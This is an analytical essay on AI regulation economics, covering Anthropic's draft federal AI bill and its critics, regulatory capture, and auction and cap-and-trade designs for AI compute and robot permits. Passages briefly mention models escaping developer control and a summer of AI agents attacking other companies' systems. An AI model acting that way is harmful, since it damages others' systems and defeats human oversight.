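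The request for antitrust relief is little evidence of the companies' motives. A company that fears AI and one that wants to save money on research may both refuse to slow down unless their rivals do the same, so both would ask for permission to coordinate. A law that set the pace would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another. They can also lobby for such a law together. Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the lobbying is meant to hurt competitors.

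### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. The draft was based on a framework that the company had released in June, when Amodei called for faster political action on AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order. Independent evaluators would examine the models, and the companies could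 pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden, or preempted, some state AI safety laws.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicts that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The result in Gujarat gives some support to his prediction.

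Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would have overridden state laws, only Congress could have tightened the rules. But Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

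*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legal language for offices that had asked to see it, and left out newer ideas such as pacing. He promised to revise the section on preemption so that states kept a larger role. He defended requiring a court order to stop a model because that power is substantial and officials could abuse it. He said the risk thresholds came from existing California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

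Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse their power but thinks the government must be able to stop a frontier model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes would be irreversible. He also rejects the defence of the thresholds. He argues that they were a compromise with an industry that was then in a stronger political position, and that a summer of incidents in which AI agents attacked other companies' systems had since weakened that position.

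Amodei went further than Cimino in his December post. He accepted responsibility for the mistakes, said the section on preemption was too broad, and admitted that he had never read the draft. That last admission makes a personal scheme less likely, but it also means that a leading AI company was giving legislators a bill its chief executive hadn't read. He now says Anthropic will support bills that match his five principles for AI law, with federal rules mainly as a minimum that states can exceed.

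The draft doesn't fit the usual story that incumbents want strict rules to keep out small rivals. Loose audits are cheap, a single national rule saves small companies legal work, and making models hard to block helps anyone who releases one. Anthropic's main benefit would have been protection from the government, which had used export controls in June to restrict two of the company's models. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration. Even that protection is uncertain, because Stanciuc says the draft would have barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model, while Cimino says it left export controls and other national security powers in place.

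This doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for proving capture. Critics have a fairly clear idea of what the public interest requires, and Anthropic tried to influence the law, but policy hasn't changed because Congress hasn't adopted the draft. If Congress later passed a bill with the same limits on blocking, the evidence would be much stronger, especially if officials had advised against those limits.

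### Telling concern from self-interest

Both motives can support the same rule, a pattern the economist Bruce Yandle named in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He observed that Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for a day. A single company can have both motives. Karpf believes Amodei means what he says but thinks Anthropic's commercial ambitions come first, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while warning about the risks.

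Amodei says he studied public choice theory, the branch of economics that Buchanan and Tullock helped to found, while working on SB 1047. According to the translation by 凤凰网科技, he concluded that capture does happen in some industries but that critics' attempts to apply the idea to AI make almost no sense. He doesn't explain why in the post, and AI has several features that Stigler would have expected to encourage capture, such as a small number of companies with a great deal at stake.

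He gives one detailed example of a position that looks selfish but may not be. He argues that agencies that can block any model at will may become lax because nobody forces them to follow a careful procedure, and that an agency that has to justify itself in court may be stricter in practice. This is possible, but he offers no cases, and an agency might also avoid going to court because litigation is slow and the agency might lose.

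Behaviour is better evidence than explanations. A company's support for a limit is more convincing if the company

- takes on costs before the law requires it, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators and its 14-day waiting period
- supports exemptions for its smaller rivals
- took the same position before it became a leader
- would accept a limit that lowered its profits, such as a tax in place of a free quota
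- asks for the same things in private as in public.

Anthropic does reasonably well on the first three. Amodei was already asking the Senate for AI regulation in 2023, and Anthropic had only about 500 employees when it worked on SB 1047. But a 14-day wait is a minor burden, and Karpf argues that Anthropic mainly wants the government to require practices it has already adopted, which would cost its competitors more.

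In the four-company example, a firm that cared only about reducing output would accept the $10 tax, although it would earn $100 million less than with a free quota. Anthropic hasn't really faced this fourth test, because the companies' 2026 proposals consist mostly of audits, waiting periods and safety requirements, with no permits for the government to sell. Erickson suggests legal liability as another test, because its cost to Anthropic would grow with the harm a product does, while the cost of an audit is fixed. Cimino says that the draft bill left liability under state common law unchanged, which weakens Erickson's criticism.

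The leaked draft is the best evidence on the fifth test, and it counts against Anthropic because it was weaker than the essays Amodei was publishing around the same time, including the one on pacing. His explanation, that the staff were still working out how to write the newer ideas as law, is believable. The bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will show whether it was true.

Erickson also points out that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund groups that campaign for AI safety. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the investors created the movement to enrich the company. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. He may have invested because he was worried about that risk, but he would still make money if the rules helped Anthropic.

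Someone could know exactly why a company made a proposal and still not know whether the proposal is good. In the four-company example, customers pay $60 under a free quota whether the companies asked for it out of fear or greed.

### Companies that gain from having no limits

Opponents of limits have money at stake too. In the earlier example of a limit on new chips, the chip seller lost $8 billion a year when buyers held the permits. It could spend nearly that much each year to prevent the limit and still be better off than under the limit.

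Investors in young AI companies may lose from rules that add fixed costs or restrict open models. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's idea to accuse supporters of AI regulation of being bootleggers. His firm had invested in AI itself and has since paid for much of Leading the Future. Amodei says one investor made extreme threats, which he compares to the mafia's, to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright. Erickson names Meta as the competitor that an approval system would harm most, because of its open models. By the same reasoning, Meta would gain a great deal from having no such system.

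The largest effort to prevent regulation came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, without a strong federal standard to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban, while Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so well-funded companies don't always get what they want, even when most of the voters who would benefit from a rule aren't organised.

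AI companies don't divide neatly into those that want limits and those that don't. Brockman helped pay for Leading the Future, then joined Altman in November 2026 in proposing shared limits on AI capabilities. Trump rejected regulation, saying it would drive the leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while his former adviser Sacks accused the same companies of wanting it so they could form a cartel. The same rules are unlikely to do both, though strict rules could bankrupt the leaders and mild ones could enrich them. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that companies were responsible for making AI safe, which left the decisions to the companies whose motives were in dispute. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei himself warned in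 an essay that November against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves.

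## What changes if permits are auctioned?

An auction moves the rent from companies to the public. In the chip-hour market, the government would collect the $20 billion a year that would otherwise go to whoever received free permits. Customers would pay about the same either way, because free permits raise the cost of computing just as much. But the $20 billion depends on many companies bidding against one another, and an auction of rights to build frontier AI might attract very few bidders.

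### How a uniform-price auction works

Governments that auction pollution permits usually take sealed bids and charge every winner the same price. Each company privately states how many permits it wants and the most it would pay for each, and can make several bids at different prices. The auctioneer accepts the highest bid first and works down the list until the permits run out. In the example below, every winner pays the highest losing bid, but some auctions use the lowest winning bid instead.

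Suppose the government offers 10 billion permits and receives these invented bids.

| Bidder | Permits wanted (billions) | Bid per permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large company | 4 | $5.00 |
| Cloud company | 3 | $4.00 |
| Older rival | 2 | $3.00 |
| Start-up | 1 | $2.50 |
| Large company, second bid | 2 | $2.00 |
| Small company | 1 | $1.00 |

The first four bids use up the 10 billion permits. The highest losing bid is $2, so all four winners pay $2 per permit and the government collects $20 billion. The large company pays the same price as the start-up, although it bid twice as much.

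A dependable supply of permits probably matters more to the start-up than paying the same price as incumbents, because free permits didn't lower incumbents' cost per hour. When permits were free, the start-up had to find an incumbent willing to sell. With an auction every three months, it can buy from the government on a known date. It also no longer competes with rivals that were given billions of dollars' worth of permits.

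An auction also makes the permit price public. The regulator can then tell whether the cap is barely restraining anyone, as it would be if permits sold for 10 cents, or whether companies are giving up very valuable work, as they would be at $20.

### When there are few bidders

The large company in the table made a mistake by placing its second bid, which won nothing but set the price for everyone. Without it, the highest losing bid would have been the small company's $1. The large company would have paid $4 billion instead of $8 billion for the same 4 billion permits, and the government's revenue would have fallen to $10 billion. Economists call holding back bids to lower the price "demand reduction". Companies can do it without any agreement between them, and it is hard to prove because there is no record of a bid that was never made.

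Bidders who cooperate can do better still. If only two companies could use the permits and each wanted 8 billion, they would normally bid the price up. But if each asked for only 5 billion, they would split the whole supply at the lowest price the government would accept.

A company may also bid more than a permit is worth to use, to keep it from a rival. Suppose the large company raises its bid to $2.60 for 1 billion of the extra permits. It outbids the start-up, whose losing bid of $2.50 becomes the price. The large company pays $12.5 billion instead of $8 billion and gets extra permits worth about $2 billion to it, so it comes out ahead if removing the start-up as a competitor is worth more than $2.5 billion. Government revenue rises to $25 billion, so high revenue is poor evidence that an auction put the permits to their best use.

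This tactic works best against the lowest winning bidder. To shut out the cloud company, which bid $4, the large company would first have to outbid everyone who bid less.

### Carbon permits in the north-eastern United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market run by American states, mostly in the north-east. Power stations above a certain size need a permit for each short ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Unlike the early European market, RGGI auctioned about 90 per cent of its permits from the start. At the first auction, in September 2008, bidders asked for about four times the 12.6 million permits on offer. The permits sold for $3.07 each, raising $38.6 million.

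The states hold a sealed-bid, uniform-price auction every quarter. Banks, traders and environmental groups may bid alongside power companies, but a bidder and its affiliates together may buy no more than 25 per cent of the permits in one auction. The states set a reserve price, below which they won't sell.

The reserve price soon mattered because a recession and cheap natural gas pushed emissions far below the cap. In September 2011 bidders bought only about 7.5 million of 42 million permits, at the reserve price of $1.89. Without a reserve, the price might have fallen close to zero. The states cut the cap by 45 per cent in 2014, and the price reached $4 that March. It was $25.75 in September 2024, and by the end of that year the auctions had raised more than $8 billion. If the states had given the permits away, most of that money would have gone to the owners of power stations.

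The outside firm that monitors the auctions has repeatedly reported no material evidence of anti-competitive behaviour. That is encouraging, although companies had little to gain from manipulating a price that was already at its minimum. The sealed bids may also have helped. *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Holt et al., 2009) reports laboratory auctions in which participants who could talk to one another colluded more successfully when the price rose in open rounds than when they submitted sealed bids.

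RGGI is a favourable case, though, because it has dozens of bidders, and power companies have less reason than frontier developers to keep permits from a particular rival.

### Radio spectrum

Radio spectrum is closer to frontier AI in this respect, because a few large phone companies compete for the rights and want to know who else gets them. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to choose licence holders at hearings, where lawyers argued over which applicant would serve the public best. The hearings were so slow that in the 1980s the FCC switched to lotteries for mobile phone licences, and it received nearly 400,000 applications. A group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a phone company for $41 million. The lottery gave the rent to people who had no plan to run a network, and customers had to wait while the licences changed hands.

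Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, and the first, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million. The auctions have since raised more than $230 billion, but they haven't stopped the largest companies from winning. In the auction of mid-range frequencies that ended in 2021, Verizon and AT&T made about 85 per cent of the $81 billion in winning bids. They may have been the best users of that spectrum, since they had the most customers, but the winning bids don't show how much they paid to use it and how much to keep it from others. In 2013, the Justice Department warned the FCC that companies might bid to keep spectrum from others. The FCC then reserved some low-frequency spectrum in its next big auction for companies that held little of it.

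Bidders have also found ways to cooperate without meeting. Early spectrum auctions had open rounds in which companies could bid any dollar amount. In an auction that ended in 1997, US West was competing with a smaller company, McLeod, for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West then bid for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been winning, using amounts that ended in 378. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz, who documented such tactics, found that only a few bidders used them regularly, and that those bidders paid less. The FCC later restricted the amounts that companies could bid.

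Help for small businesses went wrong more than once. In 1996, the FCC sold a block of mobile licences that only smaller companies could buy, gave most of them a 25 per cent discount and let them pay over ten years. Bids came to about $40 per person in the licensed areas, compared with about $15 in an auction of similar licences a year earlier. The easy credit probably contributed, because bidders could profit if spectrum prices rose and declare bankruptcy if they fell. NextWave, the largest winner, agreed to pay $4.7 billion and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and resold them, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was illegal. By then, much of the spectrum had been idle for years.

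In a later auction, which ended in January 2015, two little-known bidders, Northstar and SNR, made winning bids totalling $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. DISH, a satellite television company, owned 85 per cent of each. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that DISH in effect controlled both bidders, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

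Discounts for some bidders can increase the government's revenue. In *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity* (1996), Ian Ayres and Peter Cramton studied a 1994 auction of regional paging licences in which businesses owned by women and minorities received large discounts. They estimated that the discounts raised government revenue by 12 per cent, because the favoured bidders forced the others to bid higher. The effect depends on the favoured companies being strong enough to compete but not so strong that they would have won without the discounts.

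### Remedies and their costs

Limiting how much each company can buy is the most direct protection against a dominant bidder, but it can weaken competition in a small auction. If the government applied RGGI's 25 per cent limit to the bids in the table, the large company and the cloud company could buy only 2.5 billion permits each. Bids would then total 9 billion, so a billion permits would go unsold and every buyer would pay the reserve price. With four bidders, a 25 per cent limit removes all competition, because each can buy its full share whatever it bids. The limit works in RGGI because dozens of companies take part.

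Regulators also have to decide which companies to treat as a single bidder. This would be harder in AI than it was with DISH, because cloud and chip companies own parts of several developers and supply most of their computing power.

The government could set aside some permits for start-ups, universities or public bodies. If it reserved a billion permits for universities that would pay $1 each, it would raise about $1 billion less than by selling them at $2. It would also have to either let the universities resell the permits, which turns the set-aside into a cash grant, or ban resale even when a university no longer needs them. Set-asides can attract bidders to an auction they would otherwise expect to lose. Britain reserved one of its five mobile licences for a newcomer in 2000, and 13 companies bid. The five licences raised about €650 per resident. In Switzerland later that year, nine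 companies planned to bid for four licences, but mergers and withdrawals left only four. They paid the reserve price, about €20 per resident.

A higher reserve price would have protected the Swiss government, and it also limits the damage from demand reduction. With a reserve of $1.80 in the chip-hour auction, the large company could have pushed the price down only to $1.80 instead of $1, and the government would have received $18 billion. But if the reserve is higher than what permits are worth to companies, useful permits go unsold, although a government that thinks its cap is too loose may welcome that.

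Permits that last only a year or two make it expensive to keep a rival out, since a company hoarding them has to win every auction. They also make investment riskier. A company may spend several years building a data centre and many more paying for it, and a lender would worry that the company might fail to buy new permits after its first ones expire. Governments can reduce this risk by selling some permits in advance.

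Regulators could also discourage hoarding by cancelling permits that a company doesn't use, but companies might then use permits pointlessly to keep them. Airlines normally lose a take-off slot at a busy European airport if they use it less than 80 per cent of the time. Regulators relaxed this rule during the pandemic, yet in December 2021 Lufthansa's chief executive said the group would have to make 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots. An AI company could run meaningless computations just as easily. If the cap is meant to reduce risk, it also seems perverse to punish a company for computing less. Requiring companies to offer unused permits for sale would be better, although they could ask a price that nobody would pay.

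In *Depreciating Licenses* (2022), Glen Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang propose that a fixed share of each licence revert to the state every year, to discourage holders from asking too high a price. Suppose the share is 10 per cent and the licence sells for $30 billion at that year's auction. If a newcomer wins, it pays $27 billion to the old holder and $3 billion to the government. If the old holder keeps the licence, it pays the government $3 billion. Overstating the licence's value to hold off a buyer therefore raises the holder's bill. The holder still has most of the usual reason to invest, because it keeps 90 per cent of any increase in the licence's value.

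A higher share makes licences change hands more easily but discourages investment. The regulator would also have to separate the licence from everything that makes it useful. A newcomer that bought OpenAI's licence wouldn't get its researchers or models, so few companies might be able to bid, and the richest of them could still win.

### Three designs for AI

The AI permit schemes published in 2026 range from giving all permits away to selling them all. Bornstein and Bedi proposed free permits in January, Christoph proposed auctions weighted by risk in February, and in July the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposed permits for building chips and robots.

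| Proposal | What needs a permit | How companies first get one | Likely buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Running models for customers | Free, according to computing done and energy efficiency | Large companies with inefficient hardware |
| Christoph | High-stakes training runs | Auction | A handful of frontier developers |
| AI Futures Project | Building AI chips and robots | Auction | Cloud companies, developers and manufacturers |

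### Free permits by benchmark

Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to use less energy, and they hope the scheme will help smaller ones. They leave training alone because they think a cap on it would harm research. They also reject auctions, since companies might move abroad to avoid paying. Each company whose computing exceeds a threshold would receive free permits according to the formula

A = O × B × C

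where A is the number of permits, O is the company's output, B is the benchmark and C is an adjustment called the assistance factor. Output here means the number of operations the company's chips perform for customers, and the benchmark is the energy allowed per operation. The regulator could set C at 1 for everyone, raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that behaves like a monopolist.

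Suppose the benchmark is 1 unit of energy per unit of computing. A small company that does 100 units of computing with 80 units of energy receives 100 permits and can sell 20. Bornstein and Bedi argue that this income could keep start-ups alive while they break into the market. But a large company with the same efficiency that does 10,000 units of computing would have 2,000 permits to sell. The largest companies can also buy the newest chips or design their own, so they may well beat the benchmark more easily. The smallest companies, which fall below the threshold, would get no permits.

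The formula also rewards only one kind of efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi praise DeepSeek for getting strong results with much less computing. But under their formula, a company that answered the same questions with half the operations would have half the measured output and would eventually receive half the permits. It would still spend less on electricity, but the savings wouldn't give it surplus permits to sell.

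They offer a proof that the scheme reduces computing. In their model, a company gains from more operations at a diminishing rate, pays a for each one and can buy or sell permission for one more at price b. It chooses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

where x is the number of operations and k describes how fast the gains diminish. With k equal to 1 and a equal to 0.01, a company performs 10 units of computing without the scheme. If b is also 0.01, it performs about 7.

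The proof treats a company's free permits as a fixed number, but the formula gives a company more permits when it computes more. If permits kept pace with current output, the price of an extra operation would be b × (1 − BC/E), where E is the energy the company needs per operation. For a company at the benchmark, with C equal to 1, that price is zero, so it would go on performing 10 units. A more efficient company would have a reason to perform more than before. Basing permits on output over the past two years, as the European Union does, would preserve some of the incentive to compute less, because companies would have to wait for the extra permits. But the scheme would still work more like an efficiency standard than a cap, since total permits would grow with total output.

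Companies would still need a market in which to trade permits, even though they wouldn't have to win them at auction. Only companies above the threshold would receive permits, so trading might depend on a few large buyers and sellers. A start-up with 20 spare permits would have little bargaining power if only one large, inefficient company needed them.

### Permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's proposal, a developer would need more permits for a risky training run than for a safe one of the same size. Independent evaluators would assess its safeguards, and the result would determine a risk multiplier. Suppose a run takes a billion chip-hours and permits cost $2. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 800 million permits and pay $1.6 billion, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $3 billion. (These figures are invented, as Christoph doesn't specify multipliers, the size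 of the cap or the rules of the auction.)

The weights also affect who wins the permits. If both developers would pay up to $3 for the right to use one chip-hour, the safer one can bid up to $3.75 per permit and the riskier one only $2. Spending on safety would therefore help a company in the auction as well as reduce its bill. This could favour a careful start-up over a larger, less careful rival, but large companies can afford more evaluations and safety staff. The weights also make the evaluators' judgement worth $1.4 billion on a single run. The Gujarat experiment is a strong reason not to let developers choose and pay their evaluators.

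The weighting also affects how much computing the cap allows. If improved safeguards lowered every company's multiplier from 1 to 0.8, the same number of permits would allow 25 per cent more computing. That increase is reasonable if the multipliers measure risk accurately, but if evaluators have merely become more generous, they have loosened the cap without a vote.

Christoph compares the weights to rules that make banks hold more capital against risky loans. He acknowledges that companies might split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance. He would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties. The auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, so part of the rent would go to people outside the leading developers' home countries.

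The shortage of bidders would be worst in this design, because only companies planning very large training runs would need permits. Of the seven frontier developers that Third Way listed, Mistral and DeepSeek are based outside the United States, so an American auction might attract only five. With a 25 per cent purchase limit, together they could bid for at most 125 per cent of the supply. If each bid for 20 per cent instead, the price would fall to the reserve. With so few bidders, the auction would need a high reserve price to collect much of the rent, and the regulator would have to estimate that price with little help from the bids, which would make the auction close to a tax.

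### Permits for chips and robots

*Plan A* is both a scenario and a policy recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, governments make AI research public, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. AI-run industry must stay in special economic zones, which governments monitor closely. According to Growiec and colleagues, permits for building robots and compute would be auctioned under the plan, and the winners could resell them. The revenue would pay for a dividend to every citizen.

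In the scenario, the caps would still let total robot and compute production grow up to fourfold a year, although Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year. In 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000, and the dividend is $45,000 a person.

These figures are roughly consistent. If there are 80 million robots in total, four times as many as a year earlier, companies built 60 million that year. Permits for those robots would have raised $12 trillion, or about $35,000 for each of 340 million Americans. Permits for the new chips could raise the rest at about $900 per H100-equivalent.

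The later figures are harder to believe. An episode of the podcast Buying Into the Singularity with two of the plan's creators describes a dividend of $1 million a year that grows to $10 million by 2040. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, as dating the $1 million to 2035. Paying $1 million each to 340 million people would take $340 trillion a year, more than ten times what the American economy produced in 2025. If the money came only from robot permits, and the cap had grown fourfold a year since 2032, each permit would have to sell for about $90,000. If the cap had only doubled each year, each permit would have to sell for about $1.1 million. Whether the dividend is affordable could therefore depend on whether the cap grows fourfold or twofold a year.

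Krier doubts that permit revenue could support such payments, or that the economy will grow by 50 per cent in 2032. He thinks the scenario moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that can legally and reliably replace nearly all workers. The plan's creators reply that they have explained their growth forecast elsewhere, but they don't address permit revenue separately. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the economic forecasts too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. The slowdown in AI development might survive, but slower growth would lower the permit price and shrink the dividend. That would be a serious problem in a scenario where, according to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

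Krier also objects to the state creating and administering scarcity rents, because a small elite would decide how much computing and robotics the world could have. In the comments below the reply, one of the plan's defenders calls cap-and-trade the most libertarian way to regulate. An auction would let the market decide who builds the robots, but officials would still set the total, which is what Krier objects to. In *Plan A*'s suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) lists the design of a regulator that won't be captured as an open problem.

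Growiec and colleagues show that selling the permits and paying out the revenue has much the same effect as a tax on robots and computers that funds a basic income. Incomes would become more equal, but a few people would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax on capital, because companies have to buy them before they build anything. To spread ownership as well, a government would have to give citizens shares they couldn't sell.

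Some of the rent might never reach the public. The reply to Krier predicts that Nvidia would still make large profits under the plan. It also predicts that AI companies would gain the most from an economy transformed by AI, although they would earn much less at first than in an unrestricted race. If Nvidia could raise its prices under the cap, companies would bid less for permits and the dividend would fall, as in the earlier example where the chip seller took the whole $20 billion.

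Another criticism is that the cap allows too many chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder, because companies could switch all that computing to AI research at once if the agreement collapsed. Larsen suggests a version of the plan that limits computing more tightly and relies less on restricting algorithms. Fewer chips would make each permit more valuable. But the total rent falls once a cap becomes tight enough, as the chip-hour example showed, so a safer cap might pay a smaller dividend.

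The robot auction in *Plan A* would probably attract the most bidders of the three. Car makers, farms and builders might all want robots, so no AI company could easily dominate it. The compute auction would have fewer bidders, because a few cloud companies already buy most advanced chips. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier once research is public, but they would be spread over several countries, each perhaps with its own auction. They would also need time to catch up, so at the first compute auctions after a deal, the companies already ahead would still have most of the money.

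## How do auctions and taxes change the politics?

Auctions and taxes give the public the rent from a limit, but they give companies a much stronger reason to oppose it. A company that used half the computing in the chip-hour market would be $10 billion a year better off with free permits than with an auction. Investors who want a 10 per cent return would value that difference at about $100 billion, so the company could afford to spend a lot to defeat the auction.

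Free permits can win companies' support for a limit. They also create a group of holders who would lose money if a later government abolished the limit. Those holders will defend the limit, but they will also defend their free permits, so the public may never get the rent. A government that wants both the limit and the rent has to work out how few permits it can give away and still pass the law.

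### Who won the sulphur dioxide permits

In 1990 Congress gave power companies nearly all the permits in the American sulphur dioxide programme. People expected the permits to be worth about $5 billion a year. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) used government records on 3,842 existing and planned generating units to trace who got them. Schmalensee had helped the first Bush administration negotiate the programme, and Joskow later sat on the committee that advised the EPA on its regulations.

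The rules for the years after 2000 had about 30 provisions, some of which applied to only one owner. One covered small units in power systems of a certain size with fewer than 78,000 customers, and only the city of Springfield, Missouri, qualified. Senator Quentin Burdick, who chaired the environment committee, won extra permits for power stations in his state, North Dakota. Florida won thousands of extra permits even though none of its members of Congress held a leadership post, perhaps because both parties expected close elections there.

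After this bargaining, the biggest polluters still did worse than they would have under a simple rule. That rule would have multiplied each unit's past fuel use by the lower of its actual emissions rate and the 1971 limit for new coal stations, and scaled the results to fit the cap. The table gives millions of tons, or of permits, a year.

| Generating units | Past emissions | Permits under the simple rule | Permits under the law |
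| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty | 13.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Moderate | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Clean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

States with cleaner power stations outnumbered the few with the dirtiest. Congress never voted on the allocation separately, but Joskow and Schmalensee estimate that the allocation would have beaten the plausible alternatives in both houses. The dirtiest states may also have accepted fewer permits after 2000 in return for more between 1995 and 1999, though the evidence for this is weak. The free permits seem to have won votes state by state, and the companies with the most to lose didn't get the most compensation.

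Congress kept the legal right to cancel the permits without paying for them. Joskow and Schmalensee expected that to be politically difficult, because companies traded the permits like property and the EPA had allocated them many years ahead. In 2005 the EPA issued a rule that would have made power companies in eastern states hand over two permits for each ton they emitted, and later almost three. Several companies sued, and in 2008 a federal appeals court agreed that the EPA had no authority to devalue the permits this way. But the court also struck down the rest of the rule. Companies then expected to need fewer permits, so the price fell sharply and permit holders lost money despite the ruling in their favor.

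### How many free permits would be enough?

Companies that can recover most of the cost of permits from their customers don't need many free ones. If we ignore lost sales, the share of permits that would leave an industry's profits unchanged is roughly

s = 1 − ρ

where ρ is the pass-through. If companies pay $20 billion for permits and recover $17 billion through higher prices, free permits worth $3 billion, or 15 per cent of the total, would make up the difference.

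Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2010) reached a similar figure with a detailed model of the American economy, in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*. They found that giving away less than 15 per cent of carbon permits would generally prevent losses in the eight industries that a cap would hurt most. Giving away all the permits would more than double profits in many cases. For electricity generators alone, Burtraw, Palmer and colleagues (2002), in *The Effect on Asset Values of the Allocation of Carbon Dioxide Emission Allowances*, estimated that 7.5 per cent of auction revenue would preserve the value of existing power stations. These figures come from models, and an industry that breaks even as a whole can still contain companies that lose heavily.

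The Waxman-Markey bill, the most serious American attempt at a national carbon cap, gave away much more. President Obama's budget had proposed auctioning every permit. *Freely Allocating GHG Allowances* (Weiss and Sarro, 2009) reports that many of the companies that the cap would cover wanted a large share free, at least at first, and that some argued they would otherwise lose business to foreign competitors. According to Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?*, the bill gave away 85 per cent of permits in the opening year, including 35 per cent to electric utilities. Joe Barton, a senior Republican, accused the bill's sponsors of buying votes. The Congressional Budget Office valued the permits at $973 billion over a decade, and the government would have sold only about a fifth of them, according to Legal Planet's *What Does the CBO Report on Waxman-Markey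 Actually Mean?* (2009).

Not every free permit was a gift to shareholders, so it would be misleading to compare 85 per cent directly with 15. Many would have gone to local electricity distributors, which had to use the value to help their customers. The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate Bill Analysis, Part 1* (2009) counts those distributors as polluting industries and concludes that such industries would get 57.3 per cent of the permits between 2012 and 2025. The economist Robert Stavins looked instead at who would finally receive the money over the life of the programme, and put private industry's share below 20 per cent. His figure may be too low, because some of the distributors' customers were businesses, and the Congressional Budget Office expected those businesses to keep their share of the relief as profit.

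The free share would also have fallen over time. It would have come to 60 per cent over the whole period from 2012 to 2050, according to the Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Distribution of Allowances under the American Clean Energy and Security Act* (2009). The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. The free permits may have decided such a close vote, but they weren't enough to get the bill through the Senate, which never voted on it.

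### Europe gave first and sold later

The European Union started with free permits and took them away from one industry at a time. When it revised its carbon market in 2009, power companies were in a weak position because economists had documented their windfalls and the companies couldn't threaten to move power stations to another continent. From 2013, most of them had to buy all their permits.

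Manufacturers did better because they could plausibly say that they would lose sales to foreign factories. The EU's list of industries at risk of this covered nearly all industrial emissions. The EU is now phasing out free permits for steel, cement and a few other products between 2026 and 2034, while charging importers for the carbon in the same goods. Most power companies got free permits for eight years, and steelmakers will have had them for almost thirty. A government can take the rent back later, but it may have to wait until permit holders can no longer argue that they would lose sales to foreign competitors.

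### Canada's rebates

If companies will oppose a charge, a government can try to win over voters by sending them the money it raises. Canada did this from 2019 in provinces that had no equivalent charge. The federal government charged for the carbon in fuel and returned about 90 per cent of the revenue to households. By 2024 the charge was C$80 a tonne, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. The parliamentary budget officer calculated that the average household got back more than it paid. The opposition Conservatives nevertheless campaigned to "axe the tax", and the Liberal Mark Carney ended the charge from 1 April 2025, soon after he became prime minister.

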